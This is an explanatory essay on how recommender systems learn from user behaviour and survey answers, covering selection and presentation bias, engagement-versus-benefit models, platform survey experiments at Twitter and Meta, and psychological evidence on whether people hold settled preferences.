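# Asking Users What They Want: Selection and Presentation Bias in Recommender Systems

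## How recommender systems learn what people want

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a catalogue too large to look through. Such systems fill the rows of a Netflix homepage, the "Up next" panel beside a YouTube video, the feeds of social networks and the suggestions in online shops. To choose well, the software has to estimate how much each user would like each item, most of which the user has never come across.

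Engineers estimate what people want partly from what users do and partly from what they say when a service asks them. Critics of systems that rely on behaviour often propose asking users more, because they consider clicks and viewing hours a poor guide to what people want. But answers also have weaknesses. Some people answer far more than others, some items get far more answers than others, and the way a service asks a question can change the answer.

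### Predicting one person's taste from other people's

Many recommender systems rely on collaborative filtering, which uses the recorded tastes of many people to predict the taste of one. *Recommender Systems*, by Jannach, Zanker and Felfernig, describes its premise as the idea that users who shared interests in the past will have similar tastes in the future. In an example from a YouTube blog post, if people who like the same tennis videos as you also tend to enjoy jazz videos, the site may recommend jazz to you, even if you have never watched any. The calculation uses only the overlap in people's tastes and doesn't require a theory of why tennis and jazz go together.

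Matrix factorisation is a common way to do this calculation. The version in *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) assigns a short list of numbers to each user and each item. One can think of a film's numbers as measuring how much horror and romance it contains, and a user's numbers as measuring their appetite for each, although in practice nobody labels them. To predict a rating, the software multiplies each of the user's numbers by the film's matching number, adds up the products, and then adds three offsets: one for the service as a whole, one for how generously or harshly the user rates, and one for how well or badly the film is generally rated.

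Suppose a user scores 1.5 for horror and −1 for romance, and a film scores 1 for horror and 0.5 for romance. Multiplying the two scores for each genre gives 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1. Adding an overall offset of 3.4 stars, a user offset of −0.2 and a film offset of 0.3 gives a predicted rating of 4.5 stars. The software adjusts all these numbers to bring its predictions as close as possible to the recorded ratings, with a penalty that discourages extreme values. Any imbalance in the recorded ratings therefore carries over into the numbers.

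Commercial systems draw on much more than this. Netflix lists viewing history, ratings, genre, actors, time of day and device among its inputs, and excludes age and gender. But these systems still depend on past records. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a feedback loop in which users produce data, a model learns from the data, and the model's recommendations influence what users do next.

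### Behaviour and answers

Researchers divide the data recommender systems learn from into implicit and explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as clicks, purchases and watch time, from which a system infers preferences. Explicit feedback is anything a user deliberately tells the system about their preferences, such as a rating, a survey answer, a chosen topic or a typed request.

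Jannach, Lerche and Zanker (2018), in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, distinguish explicit from implicit feedback by the user's intention. Someone who presses "like" on a song means to rate it, while someone who plays it forty times may simply want to hear it. The amount of detail in the signal doesn't matter, so a "like" counts as explicit even though it carries no more information than a click. Inferring a preference from behaviour takes some guesswork, because a long viewing time can mean interest or distraction, and links at the top of a list attract clicks partly because of their position.

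Jannach and colleagues treat explicit and implicit feedback as a continuum. A viewer may give a film four stars as a private reminder, without meaning to instruct the software. A "like" for a musician is an explicit statement about the musician but only indirect evidence about any one of the songs.

Services collect explicit feedback in several ways, of which five are the most important here:

- Star ratings and thumbs record a verdict on a single item. Netflix used a five-star scale for much of its history and then switched to thumbs. According to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, a thumbs-up requests similar suggestions and a thumbs-down takes the title off the member's homepage.
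- Sign-up questions come before the system has any behaviour to go on. A news app might ask a new reader to tick topics such as politics or football. Netflix asks new members to pick a few titles they like, though they can skip the step, and their later viewing overrides the picks.
- One-question surveys appear in a feed or after a video. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the viewing time as "valued" only if the answer is four or five.
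- "Show less" buttons let a user object to something on the screen. YouTube has one marked "Not interested", for a video, and another marked "Don't recommend channel".
- Typed instructions let users state what they want in their own words. In October 2026 Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt through which users can add or remove interests, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reported.

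*Interacting with Recommenders* (Jugovac and Jannach, 2017) covers other ways to ask users what they like, including side-by-side choices between two items, dialogues that guide a shopper towards a product, and personality quizzes. It uses the term "preference elicitation" for all such methods, though the term most often refers to questions asked at the start, when a service knows little about a new user.

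These methods differ in who takes the initiative. With a survey, the service chooses whom to ask, about which item and when, and the user decides only whether to reply. With stars, thumbs and "show less" buttons, the user decides what to comment on, but only from among the things the service has shown. A star rating applies to one film, whereas a request for "more cooking, less politics" applies to thousands of posts, which the software has to identify.

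### Two tables and a report

Representing users' preferences as a table makes it easier to distinguish the things that can go wrong with their answers. The table, Y, has a row for every user and a column for every item. Each cell holds the user's true liking for the item, say from one to five stars. No service has access to Y, so the recommender's task is to estimate it. The table also assumes that every user has a definite liking for every item, which is open to dispute.

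A second table, O, has the same shape but contains only ones and zeros. A one means the service has received an answer about that item from that user, and a zero means it has not. For a large catalogue, nearly every cell is zero. A cell's propensity is the probability that it contains a one. Schnabel and colleagues use these two tables to set out the problem, and they assume that an observed rating is the true rating.

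That last step does not account for the fact that people's answers do not always match what they like. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) separates true preferences from ratings. For the simplest case, where a user either likes an item or does not, the paper describes the gap with two error rates: how often users give a negative rating to something they like, and how often they give a positive rating to something they do not. The answer a user gives is the report, R. The service sees R rather than the true preference, and only in the cells where O is one.

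Ruth, an imaginary film-goer, uses a service with six films. She loves horror, finds dramas passable and dislikes romances, much like the "horror lovers" in a toy example from Schnabel and colleagues. She has rated both horror films and one drama. Before she watched the drama, the service showed her a predicted rating of 4.5 stars. She thought the film was worth three stars but, with the prediction in mind, gave it four.

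| Film | True liking (Y) | Observed (O) | Report (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror film A | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Horror film B | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Drama A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Drama B | 3 | 0 | none |
| Romance A | 1 | 0 | none |
| Romance B | 1 | 0 | none |

### Representativeness and independence

Engineers treat users' reports as ground truth, the record they use to train a model and check its predictions. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) names two conditions that the reports should meet to serve this purpose.

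To be representative, the observed ratings must be a random, or at least unbiased, sample of all possible user-item pairs. A general film service whose only ratings come from teenagers and concern horror movies would fail this requirement. Missing ratings are not harmful in themselves. If Ruth had rated one film of each genre, half her row would still be empty, but her true liking for the rated films would average three, the same as for all six. Missing ratings cause problems when they follow a pattern. Ruth's ratings are what statisticians call "missing not at random", meaning that the chance that a rating is absent depends on what it would have been.

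Independence requires a user's report to depend only on their judgement of the item, not on the system's predictions. Adomavicius and colleagues distinguish between the time before a user consumes an item and the time after. A recommendation is meant to influence the user beforehand, because its purpose is to steer people towards films they will enjoy. But once Ruth has seen the drama, the 4.5 on the screen should not affect her rating. Their condition covers only what the system recommends or predicts. It makes sense to extend it to everything the system showed, because the wording of a question, the number of stars on offer and the other films in view are equally irrelevant to the drama's merits.

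Selection bias is the error that arises when representativeness fails, because the answers collected are not a representative sample of users, items or occasions. Presentation bias is the error that arises when independence fails, because features of the question or display unrelated to the item change the report. In the tables, selection bias comes from the pattern of ones in O, and presentation bias comes from differences between R and Y caused by the display. Differences with other causes, such as Ruth hitting the wrong star by accident or a seller posting fake ratings, are not presentation bias.

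The literature does not use either term consistently. Chen and colleagues write that definitions of "bias" in this field are often vague and that different papers mean different things by "selection bias". They use that term only for the effects of users' own choices about what to rate, and call the effects of what a system shows people "exposure bias". Both processes determine which cells of O contain a one, so the broader definition covers both. "Presentation bias" had a narrower meaning in earlier work on search engines. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* applies it to clicks that a result gets because of its position instead of its relevance. Adomavicius and colleagues use the terms "non-representativeness" and "preference pollution".

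The terms vary, but the distinction is fairly stable. *AutoDebias* (2021) expresses it in terms of probability. Some biases change how often each user-item pair appears in the data, while others change the rating recorded for a pair that does appear. A single feature of a display can do both. The 4.5 stars beside the drama may have led Ruth to watch it, which put a one in O, and they then raised her rating, which changed R.

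Her true likings average 3 stars over all six films but 4.33 over the three she rated, so selection bias accounts for an error of 1.33 stars. Her reported ratings for those three films average 4.67, so presentation bias adds another third of a star. The service has only the 4.67 average, and can't tell from it that the figure is too high or how much each bias contributed.

An engineer who uses the same three reports to compare two models can also pick the worse one. Suppose the first model predicts five stars for everything, and the second predicts four for horror, three for drama and one for romance. Measured against Ruth's true likings for all six films, the first model is off by an average of 2 stars and the second by only a third of a star. But measured against her reports, the first is off by a third of a star and the second by a full star. With selection bias alone, Ruth would have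 reported three for the drama, and the models would have tied, each with an average error of two-thirds of a star. Schnabel and colleagues give a similar toy example, in which a clearly worse set of predictions scores better on the observed ratings.

If the engineer relies on the reports and installs the five-star model, that model will have no basis for ranking a horror film above a romance for Ruth. If the service instead trains a new model on her row, the training data will include two top marks for horror and an inflated mark for drama, but nothing to show that she dislikes romances. Her next ratings will be of films that the new model selects.

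## The argument for asking users directly

At its strongest, the case for asking users what they want has five premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

1. Users' behaviour departs systematically from what they want.
2. Users have preferences that they can report.
3. The answers a service collects represent its users and its items.
4. The question leaves the answer unchanged.
5. Ranking by users' answers therefore serves them better than ranking by their behaviour.

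The word "systematically" matters in premise 1. If people clicked the wrong thing now and then, a service could average out the mistakes by collecting more clicks. Asking becomes necessary when the errors are mostly in one direction, because more data then only reduces the uncertainty around a wrong estimate.

Premise 2 requires that the table of true likings, Y, exists. Premises 3 and 4 are the conditions of representativeness and independence. All three look reasonable at first. Most people can say whether they enjoyed a video, and a one-line question seems unlikely to change their minds. A service can also choose at random whom to ask and about what. Likes and "show less" buttons lack that advantage. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) points out that a small fraction of users produces most of the data from them.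 Later sections test these three premises, but they matter only if behaviour is a poor guide and ranking by answers helps, so premises 1 and 5 come first.

### What behaviour leaves out

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) made the best-known version of this argument in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*. By "behaviorism" they mean building and judging recommender systems on what users do, and ignoring what users say when the two disagree. Their main example comes from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's key measure was whether people watched, which could not distinguish members who got value from the service from those who were addicted to it.

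Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible explanations when a user says one thing and does another. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case the service can ignore what they say and follow what they do. Or the user may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on past behaviour will reinforce the habit. Someone who asks for documentaries but watches reality shows could fit either explanation, and their viewing record would look the same in both cases.

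The paper is a position statement with no new data. Ekstrand and Willemsen accept much of the case for implicit signals, including Xavier Amatriain's judgement, based on experience at Netflix, that they work better "almost always". They focus on the exceptions, such as when people want to eat healthier food, use less energy or escape a feed full of posts they read only to get angry. They also argue that users deserve a say in the technology they live with. That argument would hold even if asking users did not make predictions more accurate, but it supports consulting users in general more than it supports any particular survey.

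### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled the worry about addiction mathematically. They start with a guest at a party who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly all the potato chips. A host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

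In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and works through a stream of items such as videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user continues to the next one without stopping to think. This happens with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value *v* from each item while it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. With every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

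A session therefore has two parts. The user first watches the items they want, which number 1/(1 − *q*) on average, and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive self then carries on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of those costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding the two parts together gives:

Expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

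Suppose each video is worth 2 to the user while interest lasts, and the user's time is worth 1 per video. With *q* at 0.8 and no moreishness, the user watches five videos, for a net gain of 5. The platform then tries some changes to the feed.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos wanted | Unwanted extras | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
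| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Far more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 if the user came | −4 if the user came |

The platform observes session length but not net benefit. Two of the new feeds lengthen sessions from five videos to eight, so they would score equally in an A/B test, which compares randomly chosen groups of users on different versions of a service. Yet one raises the user's benefit to 8 and the other cuts it to 2. In the last row the reflective self foresees a loss and stays away, so the actual session length is zero. If a platform kept increasing moreishness, engagement would climb steadily until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. In the example this happens when *p* is five-sixths and the user watches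 ten videos, half of them unwanted.

None of this depends on greed, since the model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. Maximising engagement can still come close to maximising benefit, if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. But engagement can be misleading even when impulse plays no part, as when someone who needed one short instructional video watches a long series of them.

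The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. But a person who unwinds with silly videos and disowns them afterwards might have been right to watch them. Surveys yield much less data than behaviour, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a modest use for them, which is to find out what kind of content a platform has. If satisfaction rises with session length and then starts to fall, for instance, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and the platform might help users limit their time.

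### Some behaviour misleads more than other behaviour

Evidence from real feeds supports premise 1, with qualifications. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They compared the users' stated values, such as caring, tradition or concern for nature, with those expressed in the posts on their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking favoured among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

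Epstein and colleagues identified replies as a possible cause. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies were almost unrelated to whether a post matched, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. People often reply in order to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so the feed could learn to show people posts they object to. The sample was small, with 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and no experiment has yet confirmed the mechanism.

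If this account is right, a platform could fix part of the problem without asking users what they want, by giving less weight to replies. YouTube made a similar change in 2012, when it stopped maximising clicks alone and began to maximise a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but more users kept coming back, according to public evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Participants in their workshop, from seven large platforms, also reported that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a longer comment or bookmarking a post, tend to be better predictors of whether users will return. Premise 1 is therefore much easier to defend as a claim about particular kinds of behaviour than about behaviour in general.

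Another difficulty is that researchers need a separate measure of what people want to show that behaviour departs from it, and they usually get that measure by asking people. Epstein and colleagues measured users' values by self-report. If such reports are distorted, the distortion may explain some of the gap between what people say they want and what they do. Most of the evidence for premise 1 therefore already relies on premises 2, 3 and 4.

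### An audit of Twitter's ranking

The most direct comparison between ranking by engagement and ranking by users' answers comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. As a baseline, they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it ("yes", "no" or "indifferent").

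Overall, people liked Twitter's selection slightly better than the baseline of most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the baseline by 0.18 standard deviations. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) reported the answers as percentages in a preprint with the same title. People wanted 65% of the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose and 63% of those in the baseline. Among political tweets, they did not want 22% of Twitter's choices, compared with 16% of the baseline. Readers judged that 62% of the political tweets Twitter chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the baseline, and that 44% attacked the author's political opponents, compared with 37%.

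The two-percentage-point difference in what people say they want is much smaller than the difference in what they do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. This contrast is decent evidence for premise 1, but it would be a mistake to exaggerate the premise, since people said they wanted most of what the engagement ranking gave them.

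To explore premise 5, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the answers. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than Twitter's ranking. It was also less partisan and had fewer attacks on political opponents.

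The new timeline reduced partisanship and hostility almost entirely by removing tweets that came from the reader's political opponents or attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Readers' feelings towards either side did not differ significantly from those that Twitter's own ranking produced. Asking people what they want to see may therefore give them a calmer feed, but also one that agrees with them more. Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to people's own group.

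Part of the result arises because users had only three answers to choose from. People wanted about 64% of the tweets they rated, so a typical participant had about thirteen wanted tweets for ten places, which were filled at random from among them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties against tweets that attacked political opponents, hostility fell sharply and readers did not get more content from their own side. That version works better, but it relies on the researchers' view of what makes a good feed as well as the users' answers.

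Nobody used the new timeline, and it was bound to score well on stated preference because the researchers built it from stated preferences. The pool of tweets was also very small, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of it. Users might welcome civil posts from the other side if a larger pool contained more of them. Most importantly for a working service, the researchers knew what each person thought of every tweet, whereas a platform has to guess. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they account for only about 4% of the variation.

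### How Facebook spreads a few answers over many videos

In January 2026 Meta described a system that makes such guesses for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day it picks some viewing sessions at random and shows a single question: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day, weights them to correct for who was sampled and who responded, and converts each into a match or non-match.

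Thousands of answers are far too few to train a large ranking model from scratch, so Meta trained a small model that builds on Facebook's main one. The main model already predicts how likely a user is to take various actions on a video. The small model takes these predictions, plus other information about the user and the video, and learns which combinations go with a high survey answer. It might learn, for example, that a long viewing time is a stronger sign of a high answer when the viewer is also likely to share the video. It can then estimate the answer for people who have never seen the survey. Meta modestly boosts videos with high estimates in the ranking and moves down those with low estimates. It also uses the estimates earlier, when the system gathers candidate videos to rank.

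The approach builds on earlier work. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) describes a model for the "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons on Facebook posts, which a person might press once a month while liking posts every day. Engineers first trained it to predict common actions such as likes, then adjusted it with the rarer button presses. They noticed that users sometimes liked a post and then asked to see fewer posts like it, perhaps because they had seen enough. In such cases the like may have been sincere but a poor guide to what the person wanted next.

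Meta compared its Reels survey model with the rule of thumb it had previously used to identify users' interests. Precision, the share of videos picked as matches that users confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of all real matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures imply that users rated about 39% of the test videos as matches. Out of 1,000 videos, the old rule would have picked about 370, about 180 of them correctly, and the new model about 410, about 260 of them correctly. The gain is real, but the old rule was a weak baseline, since labelling every video a non-match would have been slightly more accurate.

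Meta then ran an A/B test on more than 10 million users. The new ranking produced 5.4% more high survey ratings and 6.84% fewer low ones. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, user retention improved, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has deployed a system with a similar purpose. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, 2026) describes how the system incorporates new questionnaire answers into the ranking in real time and keeps the far more plentiful behavioural data from outweighing them. Online tests at Kuaishou also showed consistent gains in measures of satisfaction.

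### Judging a survey model by its own survey

Meta trained a model to predict the answers to a question, used its predictions to choose videos, and then counted better answers as a success. If the question distorts the answers, this procedure rewards the distortion. Suppose people give high marks to home-repair videos because an interest in home repair sounds respectable, even when the videos bore them. The model will learn to show more home repair and the survey scores will rise, but users will be no better off. The higher scores show that the small model's predictions generalize to new people and videos, which is an achievement given how few answers it had. Concluding that users are better served also requires premises 2, 3 and 4.

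Defenders of the system can reply that engagement and retention also rose, and that Meta did not train the small model to predict either. The rise in engagement supports their case less than it seems to, because anyone who accepts premise 1 already agrees that engagement is an unreliable sign of benefit. In the two-selves example, engagement rose by the same amount whether the user gained or lost. The small model also uses predictions of engagement as inputs, so it may well favour videos that people engage with.

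Retention is better evidence. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self can prolong a session, but the reflective self decides whether to start one. A biased survey question would not by itself give anyone a reason to come back. But the user whose benefit fell from 5 to 2 would keep returning, because 2 is better than nothing, so retention reflects changes in benefit mainly among people who were close to leaving. Outside the model, habit and notifications also bring people back. Meta reports that retention rose but does not give the size of the increase.

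Together, these results make it likely that the new ranking served at least some users better, but they support a weaker claim than premise 5. Meta added a modest survey-based adjustment to a system that still runs mostly on behaviour, so its test shows the value of combining survey answers with behaviour. It cannot show what would happen if the system relied mainly on answers. Few advocates of asking users want that. Ekstrand and Willemsen accept that behaviour has a large role, and Milli and colleagues expect stated preferences to complement engagement data.

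The result may not carry over to other questions either. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop had found at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, but other surveys did not show this, and the outcome depended partly on the wording. Some platforms had also tried different wordings to find questions whose answers agreed with their existing quality measures. When a company chooses a question this way, the agreement is no longer independent evidence that the question captures what users want.

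An independent test would measure whether people's lives go better, but such effects are hard to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to promote "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and users who had spent six months without it. Such experiments can also miss effects that reach everyone, because a new ranking may change what people post, and users in both groups will see those posts.

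## Whether users have a settled preference to report

Premise 2 of the argument for asking users what they want is that they have preferences they can report. If they do, a survey may be inaccurate, but the preferences it tries to measure exist. The main evidence against the premise comes from experiments in which people give conflicting answers to questions that ought to have the same answer. But people can change an answer for several reasons, most of which are compatible with having a settled preference.

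### Noise, bias, learning and changed taste

When a user gives one answer about an item in March and another in June, the four ordinary explanations are noise, bias, learning and a change in taste. Noise is random variation around a stable average. Bias shifts answers in a particular direction for reasons unrelated to the item. If the user has learned more about the item, the March answer was a mistaken forecast. If the user's taste has changed, both answers were right at the time.

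| Cause | Example | What the service should do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A viewer thinks a comedy is worth about three and a half stars, and gives it three one day and four the next | Average the two answers |
| Bias | A viewer gives a film three stars on a blank page, and four on a page that displays a prediction of 4.5 | Rely on the answer from the blank page |
| Learning | A listener dismisses a podcast because of its title, then hears an episode and likes it | Keep the later answer |
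| Changed taste | A horror fan becomes a parent and loses interest in horror | Use the later answer from now on |

When a user rates the same item differently on two occasions, the service can't tell from the answers alone whether the cause is noise, bias from the display, learning or a change of taste. Noise should roughly cancel out over many users, since about as many answers will rise as fall. To detect bias, a service can vary the display at random and check whether the answers change with it. Learning requires some new contact with the item or information about it, while a change of taste usually lasts and affects similar items too. The causes can also combine, as when someone plays a jazz record until they understand it and ends up liking jazz.

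All four explanations assume that the user had a preference at the time of each answer. A more radical possibility is that the user had no preference until the service asked.

### Rating the same film twice

In *I Like It... I Like It Not* (2009), Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver tested how well people reproduce their own ratings by having 118 people rate 100 films on three occasions. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) between occasions, which is the square root of the average squared difference, ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 stars, depending on the comparison. Moving about a third of the ratings by one star and leaving the rest unchanged would give an RMSE of 0.557, and moving two-thirds would give 0.816.

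This inconsistency limits how accurate a recommender system can appear to be. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, treat each rating as the sum of two parts, an expected rating for that user and film and a random error that averages zero. Even a perfect system, which knew every expected rating, would miss the actual ratings by the random error. Its RMSE would equal the standard deviation of the noise, which researchers call the "magic barrier". For any other system, the squares add up:

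RMSE² = (noise)² + (typical distance from the expected rating)²

The barrier is lower than the disagreement between two rating sessions, because both sessions contain noise. If the noise is independent between sessions, the disagreement is √2 times the barrier. Dividing the figures from Amatriain and colleagues by √2 gives a barrier of 0.39 to 0.58 stars.

The team that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, reached an RMSE of about 0.857 in 2009. Even with the higher estimate of 0.58, noise would explain less than half of the winner's squared error, and the system would still have been about 0.63 stars from the expected ratings. The comparison is rough, because the contest used different people and films and its ratings may have been noisier, but it suggests that there was still room for improvement. Said and Bellogín argue that a system that improves its score below the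 barrier has probably fitted the noise. A service can lower the barrier by asking users to rate the same items again, since averaging four independent ratings halves the noise.

In spring 2011, Said and Bellogín also collected 6,299 new ratings from 306 users of Moviepilot, a film recommendation site, for films those users had already rated. People whose ratings varied widely within a category of film tended to be less consistent when they rated a film again. The correlation between the steadiness of a person's ratings within categories and their inconsistency was as strong as −0.43. The system also made more accurate predictions for people whose ratings varied little within categories. Part of the reason may be that someone who gives nearly every film the same mark is easy to predict and can easily repeat their earlier ratings.

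These studies show that most people can roughly reproduce their ratings, but this supports premise 2 less than it seems to. Said and Bellogín count changes in taste, mood and social influence as noise, which makes people look less settled than they are. But comparing two ratings can't reveal a bias that affects both. If a site displayed the same inflated prediction each time, the ratings could agree perfectly and both be too high. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, so the consistency could have begun only when they were first asked.

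### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when someone forms it while answering a question instead of retrieving it from memory. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) contrasts this view with two others: that values exist whether or not people report them accurately, like body temperature, and that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Slovic argues that the evidence, much of it from studies of gambles, fits construction best.

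In the early 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran an experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. They offered gamblers pairs of bets such as this one, using chips worth 25 cents each:

- The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Each gambler first chose between them and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% set a higher price on the long shot. Economists and psychologists call this a preference reversal, because choosing and pricing rank the same options in opposite orders.

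Random noise is a poor explanation for the reversals because it would have produced them in both directions. If 88% of all the gamblers priced the long shot higher, only about one in nine of those who chose the long shot can have priced the safer bet higher. Learning and changed tastes are also poor explanations, since the bets came with full descriptions and the reversals went so consistently one way, which leaves the method of asking. According to Slovic, people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds, whereas people who choose pay more attention to the odds. A later experiment supports this account. When researchers replaced cash winnings with prizes such as a restaurant dinner, which are harder to use as a starting point for a price, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

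The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment, hoping to discredit it. They added financial incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case participants behaved oddly around psychologists. The reversals persisted. Other researchers later eliminated them in markets with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that are absent when someone answers a one-question survey under a video.

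Preference reversals occur with things other than bets. Slovic describes an experiment in which people tended to choose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade, perhaps because people look for reasons when they choose, and the reasons for choosing clean air seem nobler. A video service could run into the same problem if it asked users to choose between a documentary and a reality show in one survey and to rate each separately in another. However, Slovic applies the theory to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs and surgical treatments, whereas people who regularly watch thrillers probably know whether they like them.

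### Arbitrary levels and a stable order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) looked for the same effect with ordinary products. They showed 55 business students six items, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each item, they asked whether the student would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most the student would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

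This is an example of anchoring, in which a value seen beforehand pulls a later judgement towards it. But more than 95% of the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness", because people compare items sensibly, but from a starting level that could easily have been different.

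They propose that people begin with a range of acceptable values. Someone might be willing to pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. A price outside the range is easy to accept or refuse, but within it something irrelevant can determine the decision. The person then treats that decision as a precedent and keeps later answers consistent with it. In one experiment, students who first considered a payment of 10 cents for listening to an unpleasant noise later asked for less than students who had first considered 90 cents, even after both groups had seen the same three amounts. If film ratings work this way, people may rate a film consistently twice because the first rating set a precedent.

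The same study gives some evidence for settled preferences. Another 90 students named a price for sitting through a noise, after considering a payment based on their social security number. Those with higher numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and those with lower numbers for $3.55. But when the students ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their social security number made no significant difference to the ranking. They seemed to know how unpleasant the noise was compared with other things, but not how much money to ask for enduring it.

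Answers were also arbitrary on scales other than money. In another experiment, people chose between drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and listening to the noise. Those who first considered one minute of noise would accept up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who first considered three minutes would accept up to 162 seconds. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely and colleagues argue that some people don't even know whether an experience is good or bad after sampling it.

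Later research leaves the size of these effects uncertain. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the results for preferences as inconsistent but those for classic anchoring tasks as robust. Maniadis and co-authors combined 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results covering many kinds of judgement, found a large effect even after correcting for publication bias, but weaker or no effects when the anchors were random numbers.

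Random anchors provide the clearest evidence that people construct preferences when asked, because a social security number has no bearing on what a keyboard is worth. However, anchoring is also least reliable when the anchor is random. The numbers a recommender shows aren't random, so they may influence people more, but some of that influence may be reasonable. A viewer who has found a service's predictions accurate can learn something from its prediction about a film they haven't seen.

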